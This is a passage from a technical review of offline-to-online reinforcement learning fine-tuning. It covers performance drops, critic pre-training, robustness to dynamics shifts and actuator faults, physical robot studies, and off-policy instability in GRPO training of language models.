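This apparent conflict with Zhou and colleagues comes partly from how performance loss is measured. Cho and colleagues score a method by the drop from its initial success rate to its lowest point in the first 100,000 steps. An agent that falls from 60% to 20%, recovers quickly and finishes at 90% has a drop of 40 points on this measure, but by the standard of Zhou and colleagues it has unlearned without forgetting.

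The difference matters for a robot that could break something during the dip. Cho and colleagues propose ANCHOR, a remedy that constrains the policy. For each state in the new data, it adds a penalty equal to a weight β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the current policy from the pre-trained one. The weight shrinks steadily to zero, after which this penalty no longer constrains the policy. The critic keeps a small conservative penalty.

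On six simulated tasks without old data, ANCHOR greatly reduced the early drop in performance and had the best average final success rate. Separate tests of its components on three tasks gave the expected results. Performance collapsed early without the penalty on the policy, while a penalty that never shrank kept the early phase stable but often led to a worse final result.

A theorem explains why staying close to the pre-trained policy might help. If the fine-tuned policy's average divergence from the pre-trained one is at most δ, the critic's average error on the states and actions the new policy encounters exceeds its error on the old ones by at most a constant times √δ. So a critic that was accurate before fine-tuning stays fairly accurate if the policy changes little. The proof assumes that small changes in the policy cause only proportionate changes in the states it visits. That assumption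 excludes the tasks that Zhou and colleagues had in mind, where one slightly different action can make the whole attempt fail.

ANCHOR's benefit was clearest when the pre-trained policy was already good. It did not improve on the pre-trained policy in a very large maze, or in a hand-manipulation task where the initial success rate was close to zero. Its penalty, like kickstarting's, applies only in states from the new data, so it would probably not protect skills that the agent needs much later. These six tasks do not test that case.

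The penalty has to refer to the original policy. Some methods instead keep imitating the actions in the replay buffer, which are the agent's own recent actions if the buffer contains no old data. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) examines this for flow policies, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small steps. The agent's actions became less and less varied, its movements shrank to a local jitter, and the critic no longer received varied enough data to learn from. Freezing the pre-trained flow policy avoided this.

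Another possible explanation is that a region of low-reward parameters lies between the pre-trained and fine-tuned networks. *SMAC* (2026) mixed the two networks' parameters in varying proportions and measured the reward of each mixture. Where fine-tuning caused a drop, the mixtures tended to perform worse than either network. On one Hopper dataset, reward rose steadily from the pre-trained to the fine-tuned parameters for three of the four methods, and the same three fine-tuned without a drop. But training need not follow a straight line between the two networks, so the low-reward region may accompany the drop without causing it.

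### Old data or old policy

The studies so far recommend preserving different things. WSRL discards the data and keeps the policy and critic. RLPD (RL with Prior Data) keeps the data and trains a policy and critic from scratch, with half of each batch from the old dataset and half from new experience. WSRL does much better than RLPD in a large maze, but much worse when a simulated hand has to move a ball.

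Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, explain such reversals by comparing how well the pre-trained policy performs with the average return in the dataset. They call the better of the two the prior and split the best performance during fine-tuning into three parts:

best performance = prior + stability + plasticity.

Stability is the lowest performance during fine-tuning minus the prior, so it is zero or negative. Plasticity is the best performance minus the lowest. If the policy starts at 60%, the data average 40%, and performance falls to 10% before rising to 90%, then the prior is 60, stability is −50, and plasticity is 80, which add up to 90.

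The equation holds by definition, so no experiment could refute it. The testable claim is that fine-tuning should preserve the policy or the data, whichever performs better. Methods that protect the policy should work better when the policy outperforms the data, and methods that replay the data when the reverse is true. If the two perform about equally well, the choice of method should make little difference.

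Li, Ni and colleagues tested this on 21 combinations of task and dataset with three pre-training methods each, for 63 settings in all. They protected the policy with either a 5,000-step warm-up or the offline method's own penalty. They preserved the data by drawing half of each batch from the old dataset, with or without first resetting the networks to random values. The version with a reset is essentially RLPD. The table counts the settings in which each approach did significantly better.

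| Result of fine-tuning | Policy better than data | About equal | Data better than policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the policy wins | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No significant difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Replaying the data wins | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The prediction was correct in 45 settings and the opposite of the result in three. In the other 15, either the prediction or the result was a tie. Always predicting that protecting the policy would work better would have been correct in 27 settings. The rule works well when one source is clearly better, but it was right in only two of the eight settings where the sources were about equal. The differences there were mostly small.

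An engineer may do less well than these figures suggest, because Li, Ni and colleagues used the better of each approach's two methods in every setting, and an engineer would have to try both to know which was better. The choice of method within an approach can matter a great deal. The warm-up beat the offline penalty in 27 of the 32 settings where the policy was the better source, because the penalty limited later improvement. Resetting the networks destroyed the initial performance, but it still helped in 13 of the 23 settings where the data were the better source.

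The study also qualifies the downward-spiral diagnosis. In a representative comparison, fine-tuning with a warm-up but no old data raised the critic's error on the old data in both regimes. The error exceeded 1,000 and the values diverged when the data were the better source, but it peaked near 100 without divergence when the policy was better. Fine-tuning can therefore succeed despite some loss of accuracy on old data, presumably because the agent no longer needs to know much about the poor behaviour recorded there.

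### Is the old critic worth keeping?

Both WSRL and ANCHOR start from the pre-trained critic and try to limit the damage it does. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pre-train only the policy, by imitation. Before going online, they create a new critic and train it briefly on the old data, usually for 10,000 steps, which takes about 30 seconds. They keep the old data in the buffer afterwards.

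They argue that most trajectories in hard datasets fail, so a critic trained offline for a long time learns that almost everything leads to a low return. A new critic is inaccurate at first but has less to unlearn. They compared the two approaches on 28 simulated manipulation tasks, using four algorithms for flow policies. The table gives some of the success rates before and after online training.

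| Task and algorithm | Pre-trained critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|
| Three cubes, task 4 (QCFQL) | 0% → 31% | 0% → 98% |
| Light puzzle, task 2 (FQL) | 13% → 13% | 3% → 62% |
| Scene, task 1 (QCFQL) | 100% → 100% | 16% → 100% |
| Scene, task 5 (FQL) | 16% → 96% | 2% → 85% |
| Four cubes, task 4 (QC) | 0% → 90% | 0% → 72% |

The new critic helped most on hard tasks where the agent made almost no progress with the old one, but the old critic did better in the last two rows. Neither critic was consistently better on the three tasks from Robomimic, a benchmark of human demonstrations. Li, Zhang and colleagues also chose the length of the critic's initial training separately for some tasks, an adjustment that the ordinary method lacks.

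The third row shows a drawback that isn't visible in the final scores: without a critic to improve on imitation, the policy began online training with a success rate of 16% instead of 100%. Critic-free pre-training can therefore avoid a collapse partly because there is less performance to lose, which is little help if the robot has to work from the first day.

Giving both agents the same pre-trained policy is a fairer test of the critic alone. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, did this on six manipulation tasks. Pre-training the critic helped little or not at all compared with random initial values, and it sometimes slowed learning. Any early advantage later disappeared.

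They give two reasons for the performance loss. First, the offline critic learns the values of the pre-trained policy, but fine-tuning needs the values of the better policy it is moving towards. Critics for the two policies ranked actions differently even when the pre-trained policy succeeded almost every time. Second, a single policy takes nearly the same action each time it reaches a given state, so the critic learns how good the state is but gets almost no evidence about which action would be better.

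The second reason may explain why WSRL benefited from the old critic in mazes, where the dataset covers almost every location, but not in the kitchen or hand-manipulation tasks, where the data are narrower. Dong and colleagues found a similar effect when they broadened the data. They trained several policies on the same demonstrations and had each collect some experience before fine-tuning, in effect a warm-up with several policies. Performance was on average 26% better than with a pre-trained critic, and it generally rose with the number of policies even when the total amount of collected experience stayed the same.

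Theory also suggests that an old critic's usefulness varies from case to case. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) gives a lower bound on the online experience needed to adapt an arbitrary pre-trained value function. It also gives a condition on the gaps between values under which adaptation is efficient.

Neither Dong and colleagues nor Li, Zhang and colleagues tested a new critic without the old data. Both groups kept the data available during fine-tuning, which lets a new critic quickly learn what the pre-trained critic had learned. If the data are no longer available, the pre-trained critic may hold the only remaining information about the returns in them.

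## Fine-tuning experiments with changed or adversarial dynamics

If the physics changes between pre-training and fine-tuning, the agent faces dynamics shift as well as policy-induced shift. The goal may then be *adaptation*, which means doing well in one new environment P′. The agent can now sample P′, so the objective is the ordinary return J(π, P′). The goal may instead be *worst-case protection*, which means doing well in every environment in an uncertainty set, including those the agent never encounters during fine-tuning.

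If a policy adapts to one change in dynamics during fine-tuning, that is weak evidence that it will withstand other changes. For example, a robot fine-tuned with a weak left knee may learn to lean to the right, and then fall if the right knee weakens instead.

### Conservatism and compensating actions

*Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) studies actuator faults, which it models by multiplying each motor command by 1 + δ, with a separate δ for each motor. With δ = −0.3, a command of 0.7 produces a torque of 0.49, so in a state where the robot needs a torque of 0.7, it has to command 1.0. If the data contain only commands near 0.7 in that state, a conservative method rules out the command of 1.0 that would compensate for the fault. Ayabe and colleagues therefore call conservative offline learning and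 robustness to such faults incompatible.

Their lemma is stated more carefully. It assumes that performing well with the fault requires a policy that differs from the behaviour policy by more than ε in some states. A method that limits this difference to ε then "cannot generally be expected" to learn to compensate for the fault from clean data. This conclusion nearly restates the assumption, since the method excludes every policy that exceeds the limit.

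The lemma doesn't apply if the dataset already contains the compensating actions often enough, as Ayabe and colleagues acknowledge. But the learner also needs evidence that these actions work better. A command of 1.0 overshoots on a healthy robot, so it looks like a mistake in clean data.

If the engineer knows the form of the fault, they could relabel the commands in the clean data so that a conservative method favours the compensating action. For example, if a command of 0.7 on the healthy robot has the same effect as a command of 1.0 on the faulty one, a recorded 0.7 would be relabelled as 1.0. Robustness therefore conflicts only with staying close to the clean data as recorded, and not every conservative method has to have this problem.

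Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) found in an earlier experiment, *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, that offline methods were more vulnerable to action faults than online ones, and that the offline methods' robustness depended on the coverage of the data. Training on datasets with perturbed actions brought no significant improvement. This doesn't refute the exception, because such data can show what a fault does without showing how to compensate for it.

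### Adversarial fine-tuning

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto's remedy is to let the agent experience faults during fine-tuning. It has three stages:

1. Pre-train the policy on clean expert data with TD3+BC, a conservative method that maximises Q(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖², where a is the recorded action. The second term keeps the policy close to the data.
2. Search for harmful faults with *differential evolution*. The search keeps a population of candidate faults and creates new ones by adding differences between candidates to the most harmful fault so far. It tests each new fault on the pre-trained policy and keeps it if the reward is no higher than under the candidate it would replace.
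3. Remove the second term of the objective and fine-tune with TD3, a standard off-policy algorithm, applying the stored faults with probability q.

Finding the faults in advance avoids a compute-intensive search during fine-tuning, but the agent no longer trains against a true worst case. With q = 0.1, the critic learns the average return when faults occur 10% of the time. The faults also stay the same as the policy changes, whereas adversarial training from scratch usually updates the adversary along with the policy.

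The tests used three simulated walking robots. Faults could change each motor's command by up to 30% on Hopper and HalfCheetah and by up to 50% on Ant. Pre-training ran for 5 million steps and fine-tuning for 1 million, with q = 0.5 on Hopper and 0.1 on the others. The table gives D4RL scores, on which an expert scores 100. "Harmful" faults are those found by differential evolution.

| Robot and test | Pre-trained only | From scratch, harmful faults | Fine-tuned, no faults | Fine-tuned, random faults | Fine-tuned, harmful faults |
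|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, healthy | 111.1 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 102.5 | 84.3 |
| Hopper, harmful faults | 13.7 | 57.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah, healthy | 96.6 | 34.2 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 89.7 |
| HalfCheetah, harmful faults | 12.1 | 27.6 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant, healthy | 119.9 | 34.4 | 127.7 | 134.2 | 130.0 |
| Ant, harmful faults | −21.0 | 24.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

Fine-tuning with harmful faults gave the best protection against them on all three robots. But fine-tuning without faults produced about two thirds of that gain on HalfCheetah and half on Ant, though almost none on Hopper. This fits the argument that conservative training had left the policy fragile, although the new data the agent learned from could also have contributed.

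Ayabe and colleagues tested the constraint more directly by keeping it during adversarial fine-tuning. The agent improved more slowly and finished with slightly lower performance than without the constraint. But once the agent could experience faults, the constraint no longer prevented it from learning to compensate for them.

Normal performance fell by 26.8 points on Hopper and 6.9 on HalfCheetah, and rose by 10.1 on Ant. Most of the loss on Hopper came from fine-tuning itself, since fine-tuning without faults lowered the score by 22.6 points. The loss also depends on the algorithm. When Ayabe and colleagues pre-trained with IQL and fine-tuned with soft actor-critic for 3 million steps, Hopper's score with harmful faults rose from 15.8 to 66.9, but its score without faults fell from 107.6 to 73.6.

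### Changing the frequency of faults

A fixed q exposes the agent to as many faults at the start as at the end. Ayabe and colleagues tried two schedules that change it during fine-tuning. The *linear* schedule raises q at a constant rate. The *adaptive* schedule tests the policy at regular intervals and changes q by

Δq = η(R̄ₙ − R̄ₙ₋₁),

where R̄ₙ is a running average of the test scores and η sets the size of the change. As long as q stays between 0 and 1, these changes add up to η times the total improvement since the start. Faults therefore become more frequent only if the policy has improved, and q falls again if the policy gets worse.

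After 3 million steps, the adaptive and linear schedules gave similar protection against harmful faults, but the adaptive schedule preserved more of the performance without faults. It scored 97.5 against 76.5 on Hopper, 93.0 against 88.7 on HalfCheetah, and 130.8 against 123.7 on Ant. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the difference to the replay buffer, which fills with experience of faults under the linear schedule.

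The Hopper result depends on when training stops. At 2 million steps, the adaptive schedule's healthy score was 75.0 and the linear schedule's was 86.8.

### Protection against other faults

The test faults were newly generated, but differential evolution had again chosen them to harm the pre-trained policy. Other faults might harm the fine-tuned policy more, so that policy's score of 83.5 on Hopper is only an upper bound on its worst-case performance.

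Ayabe and colleagues also tested faults that change at every step. *Projected gradient descent* chooses each fault by adjusting δ, within set limits, in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate. Under this attack, the pre-trained Ant policy scored 72.1, but after 3 million steps of fine-tuning with stored faults it scored only 49.6. Fine-tuning against constant faults made the Ant policy more vulnerable to changing ones, although it helped on the other two robots.

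Fine-tuning with the changing faults raised Ant's score under this attack to 97.1 but lowered HalfCheetah's healthy score from 96.6 to 70.1. The choice of fault therefore affects healthy performance as well as protection.

Even this attack is far from the worst case. An adversary that can change the fault at every step can also keep it constant, so its strongest attack must do at least as much harm as any constant fault. But the pre-trained Ant policy scored 72.1 under the changing faults and −21.0 under constant faults of the same maximum size, so the gradient search evidently missed much more harmful faults.

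### Training a new adversary after fine-tuning

A more demanding test is to train a new adversary against the fine-tuned policy. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* with controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their adversary is a neural network that can change the dynamics by pushing the robot. It can also distort the robot's estimate of its orientation and send it bad steering commands, neither of which changes the dynamics.

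The adversary is rewarded for making the robot fall. Shi and colleagues also tried the usual adversary reward, which is the negative of the robot's reward, but that adversary learned to make the robot walk badly without falling.

A simple simulated controller, fine-tuned against an adversary that could push it to only one side, fell again when a new adversary could push either way. The new adversary mostly pushed from the other side. Standard tests would have missed the controller's original weakness, because four kinds of random or constant push caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary, with pushes in the same range, made it fall every time.

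Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned a much stronger controller. During fine-tuning, it faced the learned adversary with a probability of 5% and the usual randomised disturbances otherwise, because too many attacks can make a policy overcautious. A newly trained adversary could no longer make the robot fall, even after they raised the limit on the orientation error from 3° to 5°. Testing with a new adversary gives stronger evidence of protection than testing with old attacks, although another adversary might still succeed. The average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 metres per second on any of four terrains.

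### How many studies keep a worst-case objective

At least three studies continue training a pre-trained policy against an explicit or approximate worst case. Two of them, by Ayabe and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, study walking robots. *RobustVLA* (2025) trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, against worst-case action noise. It uses a fixed dataset, so the model does not try out its compensating actions while it learns. HyTQ also has a robust objective and combines old data with new, but it does not require a pre-trained policy.

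Several methods with similar names address different problems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *RobustVLA*, fine-tune online with penalties that make the policy less sensitive to noisy observations and altered actions, without an explicit adversary. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) deals with corrupted training data. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) aims to prevent a performance drop when online training begins. Success on any of these problems does not establish a high robust value.

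### Measuring how far the dynamics have moved

More studies concern adaptation to a single new environment. Old data can help the agent learn faster there, but some recorded transitions end in states that the same actions no longer produce, so the agent has to identify which transitions are still useful.

*Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the Wasserstein distance between the old and new dynamics instead of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because the divergence can be infinite when the two dynamics lead to different next states.

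CompFlow uses *flows*, neural networks that gradually move samples from one distribution to another. One flow learns from the old data to turn random noise into next states under the old dynamics. A second flow moves those predictions to where the new dynamics would lead. If a push used to carry the cart 10 centimetres and now carries it 14, the second flow should move the prediction by 4 centimetres. The root-mean-square distance that the second flow moves many samples is the estimated gap between the old and new dynamics for that state and action.

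This distance equals the Wasserstein distance only if the flow moves the samples as little as possible overall. CompFlow therefore pairs old and new samples to minimise their total squared distance. In a continuous environment, the agent almost never records exactly the same state and action twice, so CompFlow takes states and actions from the new experience and uses the first flow to predict where they would have led under the old dynamics. It also discourages pairs whose states or actions differ.

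Starting from the old dynamics reduces the amount of data needed. Kong and colleagues prove a tighter error bound for a flow that starts from the predicted old dynamics than for one that starts from random noise, provided that the prediction is closer to the new dynamics than the noise is.

The agent then trains a policy on its new experience and on the old transitions with the smallest estimated gaps. Keeping 30% or 50% of each batch of old transitions generally worked well. The agent also receives a bonus for trying actions where the gap is large, since it has little usable data about them. A robust learner would treat a large gap as a danger, but an agent adapting to new dynamics has to explore the changed parts of the environment to learn them.

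Kong and colleagues tested CompFlow on 27 combinations of robot, dataset and physical change, with 40,000 steps in the new environment. The changes affected friction, the size of body parts or the range of the joints.

| Method | Old data used | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | none | 878 |
| BC-SAC | all | 1,920 |
| CompFlow | smallest gaps only | 2,193 |

Old data from different dynamics thus helped a lot even without selection. CompFlow had the best result in 19 combinations and tied for the best in five. About 85% of its average lead over BC-SAC comes from HalfCheetah, where returns are much larger than on the other robots, so the lead is less general than it looks. On one Walker2d task, BC-SAC had a return of 2,973 and CompFlow had 1,568.

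In a simulated wildlife task, the agent used patrol data from one Ugandan national park to learn a patrol policy for another. CompFlow scored 8.8% higher than the best alternative and 20.8% higher than soft actor-critic trained without the old data. All these scores measure adaptation, because Kong and colleagues tested the agent in the environment where it trained.

### HiP3: adaptation to higher gravity and friction

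CompFlow transfers data to the new environment, whereas HiP3, the method in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), transfers a pool of policies. It trains models of the old environment and then creates up to 100 policies, which range from optimistic ones that favour high predicted rewards to pessimistic ones that favour actions with low model uncertainty.

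HiP3 tries each policy once in the new environment and keeps the best five. At every step, it chooses one of them based on the current state and the rewards each has earned so far, and fine-tunes only that one.

The main tests raised gravity from 9.8 to 11.5 and friction by 20%, and added noise. They also rewarded forward movement less and penalized motor use more. After 100,000 steps, HiP3 averaged 77.3 across 12 datasets. MBPO, which learns a model of the new environment from scratch, averaged 59.4, while the three other fine-tuning methods in the main comparison averaged between 40.3 and 44.9. Pre-training in the old environment therefore did not guarantee an advantage, although MBPO also differs from those three methods because it uses a model.

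A harder test on six datasets set gravity to 13.5 and raised friction by 25%. HiP3 averaged 66.1 and WSRL, the method with a 5,000-step warm-up, averaged 52.9. About 70% of this lead comes from one dataset of random Hopper movements, on which HiP3 scored 65.4 and WSRL 9.5. On the other five, HiP3 led by less than five points on average.

HiP3 also gets experience beyond the 100,000 steps, because trying 100 policies for up to 500 steps each can take another 50,000 steps. A version that ranked the policies without these trials did slightly worse on four datasets, averaging 78.4 instead of 82.1.

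A separate experiment shows how changed dynamics affect the value of caution. One optimistic and one pessimistic policy were fine-tuned for each of four datasets, without the selection procedure.

| Online environment | Optimistic policy | Pessimistic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Same dynamics and reward | 57.2 | 86.2 |
| Changed dynamics and reward | 68.2 | 33.8 |

The pessimistic policy did better on all four datasets when nothing changed. After the change, the optimistic policy did better on all four, though by only 1.5 points on one. Caution about missing data evidently did not prepare the agent for different dynamics. It may have limited the exploration needed to adapt, as Ayabe and colleagues argue for actuator faults. The experiment cannot separate the effect of changing gravity and friction from that of changing the reward.

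HiP3 still lost performance at the start of fine-tuning. In 24 runs, half of them in changed environments, it took a median of 12,000 steps to recover and at most 38,000.

### DROCO: mismatched data and later changes

Suppose an engineer has plenty of data from an imperfect simulator, a little from the real robot, and no chance to fine-tune. The simulator data may not match the robot's current dynamics, and those dynamics may also change as its parts wear out. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to the data mismatch *train-time robustness* and robustness to later changes *test-time robustness*.

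An agent trained to handle mismatched data can still perform poorly when the dynamics change during testing. Researchers trained an existing method for mismatched data on two Hopper datasets, one from a robot with restricted joints and one from the normal robot. When they then restricted the normal robot's joints in testing, performance fell by 40.9% at a medium level of change and by 72.4% at a high level. The losses were larger when training used only a tenth of the data from the normal robot.

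Their algorithm, DROCO, treats the two datasets differently. For transitions from the real robot (the target environment), it uses the ordinary Bellman target. For transitions from the simulator (the source environment), it uses

r + γ min over s̄ within distance ε of s′ of V(s̄),

where s′ is the recorded next state and V is the value of the best action that the data support there. Qiao and colleagues call this update the *robust cross-domain Bellman operator*. It is a contraction with factor γ, like the ordinary robust update.

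If ε is large enough to include every next state the real robot could reach, the source data cannot make the learner overestimate values. Any distance left over protects against later changes. Suppose the simulator's next state is 3 centimetres from the real robot's and ε is 5 centimetres. The real next state can then move another 2 centimetres in any direction and still be within ε of the simulator's. A larger ε allows for more change but lowers the value estimates further.

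Qiao and colleagues present the operator as equivalent to planning for a Wasserstein set of radius ε. The equivalence holds only if no outcome may move further than ε. Under the usual definition, which they also give, ε limits only the average distance. An adversary could then move 10% of the probability a distance of 10ε, possibly to a much worse state.

In practice, DROCO trains several models on the target data, predicts with each where a source action would lead, and uses the lowest value among the predicted states, rather than searching a fixed neighbourhood. If the recorded next state is worth 10 and the models predict states worth 9, 8 and 6, the training target uses 6. An adjustable weight can make this reduction milder or stronger, because the minimum is often too pessimistic.

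To measure train-time robustness, Qiao and colleagues trained on source data from robots with altered joints and tested on the unchanged target robot. Across 16 datasets, DROCO had the highest score on nine of them, and its total score was 1,105.2, compared with 969.8 for OTDF, the next-best method.

Test-time robustness was measured by changing the target robot after training. The scores below are for HalfCheetah with expert data, where DROCO scored 67.4 and OTDF scored 79.6 before the change.

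| Change after training | DROCO's loss | OTDF's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint movement, mildest level | 19.3% | over 50% |
| Body shape, mildest level | 42.1% | 62.4% |
| Next state chosen to lower the Q-value, highest level | 37.9% | 73.6% |

DROCO also scored higher in absolute terms, with about 42 under the strongest attack on the next state, compared with about 21 for OTDF. DROCO's smaller loss with altered joints may be partly due to its source data, which came from a robot with altered joints but a normal body. Qiao and colleagues give this as the reason changes in body shape did more damage.

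## Evidence from physical robots and large pre-trained models

Policy-induced shift also occurs in physical robots and large language models, where it causes some of the same failures as in small simulated tasks. This evidence seldom involves worst-case dynamics, because researchers usually train and test these systems in one environment.

### FORCE: a warm-up for robot models

*FORCE* fine-tunes vision-language-action models for robots. Its main concern is the drop in performance at the start of online training, and it has three stages:

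1. Pre-train the policy and critic on expert demonstrations with Cal-QL, while also training the policy to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Run the policy to collect a small batch of attempts, add them to the demonstrations, and continue training on the mixture. The policy imitates only the successful attempts.
3. Fine-tune online. Half of each batch comes from demonstrations and successful attempts, and half from all the robot's online attempts.

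The second stage is a warm-up, as in WSRL, but it keeps the old data and the conservative penalty, and the policy continues to learn.

The third stage adds a filter, value-guided self-distillation. For each state from the robot's own attempts, the current policy proposes 20 actions and the critic estimates their values. If the recorded action's estimated value is at least the average of the proposals, the policy imitates the recorded action. Otherwise, it imitates the proposals at or above the average, with more weight on the best ones. For example, if three proposals have estimates of 2, 4 and 6, their average is 4, so a recorded action with an estimate of 3 is rejected and the policy imitates the proposals with estimates of 4 and 6. This improves the policy only if the critic ranks the actions correctly, so the policy can still learn to imitate a poor action whose value the critic overestimates.

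| Setting | Imitation only | FORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, six tasks, Octo model | 3.6% | 82.3% |
| Simulated, six tasks, π0 model | 42.5% | 86.9% |
| Physical Franka arm, six tasks | 45.0% | 98.3% |

The simulated results are averages over three random seeds. The best competing method, ConRFT without human help, averaged 71.1%. The simulated task of pulling a cube with a tool remained difficult, with success rates of 19% for Octo and 36.7% for π0.

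The physical tasks were placing a cup on a plate, opening a drawer, inserting a USB plug, picking up a corn cob, stacking cubes and wiping a whiteboard. Each had 50 demonstrations and 20 to 40 minutes of online training. The average success rate was 48.3% before online training, so nearly all of the gain came from the online stage. After online training, the arm succeeded 100% of the time on five tasks and 90% on the cup task. It averaged 38.9 steps per attempt, compared with 112.8 for imitation.

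The paper does not report the number of physical trials. All the rates for individual tasks are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 trials per task. If there were only 20, a perfect score would not rule out occasional failures.

The evidence for the warm-up itself comes only from simulation. Without the warm-up, performance fell as soon as online training began, and the policy needed an average of 20,000 steps, rather than 13,500, to reach 80% success on four tasks. On the physical arm, the only comparison was with imitation, so those results cannot separate the warm-up's effect from that of the filter or of online training in general.

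### Robo-ValueRL: checking the value estimates first

If poor value estimates spoil fine-tuning, it would help to detect them before training a policy. Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-ValueRL*, tested this on two physical tasks for a two-armed robot: inserting a chip into a millimetre-scale slot, and taking apart coloured blocks and sorting them onto matching plates. The study used 240 hours of demonstrations of mixed quality and more than 3,000 online attempts.

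The value estimator learns from complete recordings, without bootstrapping, to predict how close the robot is to finishing, with lower targets for failed attempts. An action counts as good if the estimate rises enough over the next 20 or 60 video frames. During training, the policy takes a quality label of "low", "medium" or "high" as input, and the robot then runs it with the label "high".

Before training any policy, Xia and colleagues checked whether the estimates rose from one subgoal to the next, rose smoothly during successful attempts, and dropped after mistakes. They compared three estimators that used different numbers of past frames. The table gives three of the five measures, followed by the success rates of the resulting policies.

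| Past frames | Subgoals in correct order | Steps with a downward jump | Largest drop after an error | Chip insertion | Block disassembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 7.3% | 35.2 | 28% | 44% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 6.7% | 41.1 | 46% | 60% |
| 30 | 95.1% | 6.9% | 35.8 | 30% | 42% |

The estimator with five past frames did best on four of the five measures and led to the best policy on both tasks. Xia and colleagues conclude that reliability strongly predicts success, but three estimators are too few to establish this, since a random ranking would put the best one first a third of the time. The 30-frame estimator also beat the one without history on four measures, but its policy was slightly worse at block disassembly.

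For online training, Xia and colleagues froze the pre-trained policy and trained a small network to make limited corrections to its actions. People stepped in to correct the robot as it attempted the task, and the value estimator selected which parts of each attempt to use for training. Three rounds of 500 attempts raised the success rate for chip insertion from 46% to 86%.

After one round, the success rate was 56%, compared with 20% for DAgger, a method that imitates all human corrections. Xia and colleagues attribute DAgger's poor result to flawed corrections. On block disassembly, one round with a less strict filter reached 84%, compared with 66% for DAgger. The stricter filter that worked best for the chip reached 70% on this task, so an engineer may need physical trials to choose the filter as well.

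In continuous recorded runs, the robot inserted the chip in 30 of 35 attempts and completed the block task in 58 of 70. With 35 attempts, the true success rate for chip insertion could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 94%.

The robot also handled some unexpected changes, such as a plate that moved to the other side of the table while the robot was reaching for it. These were individual demonstrations. Neither study systematically varied the robot's physical properties, as RobustRLlib does in simulation, or searched for the disturbance that would do the most harm.

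### Importance ratios and clipping in language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. When the model answers a maths question without using tools, these dynamics are known exactly and cannot shift, so any mismatch between the data and the model must come from the policy.

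Many researchers train such models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model generates several responses to each prompt, and a checker scores them. The *advantage* A of a response is its score minus the group's average. Many versions also divide this difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely.

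One program usually writes the responses and another updates the weights. If the two assign different probabilities to a token, the *importance ratio* corrects for the difference:

ρ = π(token | text so far) / μ(token | text so far),

where π is the policy in training and μ is the policy that wrote the response. *Clipping* then limits the effect of this ratio. For each token, the learner maximises

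min{ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A },

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, so ρ is 1.5. If A is positive, the objective stays at 1.2A even if the probability rises further, so the token no longer affects the update. If A is negative, the objective is 1.5A, and training can still lower the probability.

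The ratio for one token does not account for the earlier text, which also came from μ. Correcting for a whole response requires multiplying the ratios of all its tokens. A ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens gives the response a weight of about 21,000. Levine and colleagues warned that multiplying ratios in this way increases variance in reinforcement learning generally, and the same problem occurs in language models. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) reports a run using responses generated with model parameters ten steps old, in which a few heavily weighted responses dominated the updates and accuracy collapsed.

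### Responses from older weights

Long responses take time to generate, so many systems keep training while the sampling program continues with older weights. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update, and the number of updates S between refreshes of the sampling program's weights. They used Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on maths problems.

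In the main experiment, every run with S × η of at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ stayed stable, and every run with S × η of at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed, even with clipping. An engineer who doubles the refresh interval should therefore roughly halve the learning rate.

A lower learning rate may only delay the collapse. With 32 updates between refreshes and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the larger model's reward improved at first, then collapsed at 320 updates. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, training stayed stable for about 1,400 updates. Most configurations in the main experiment ran only once, although three repeats at the 32-update interval gave the same collapse times.

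Changing the clipping range does not remove the problem, because widening it to keep useful data that a narrow range wastes also lets in harmful updates. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a test with very old responses in which allowing ratios of up to 5 restored strong early learning, but the run later collapsed.

### The same weights with different software

The sampling and training programs can produce different results even with the same weights, because they round numbers differently and add them in a different order. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which ones are used.

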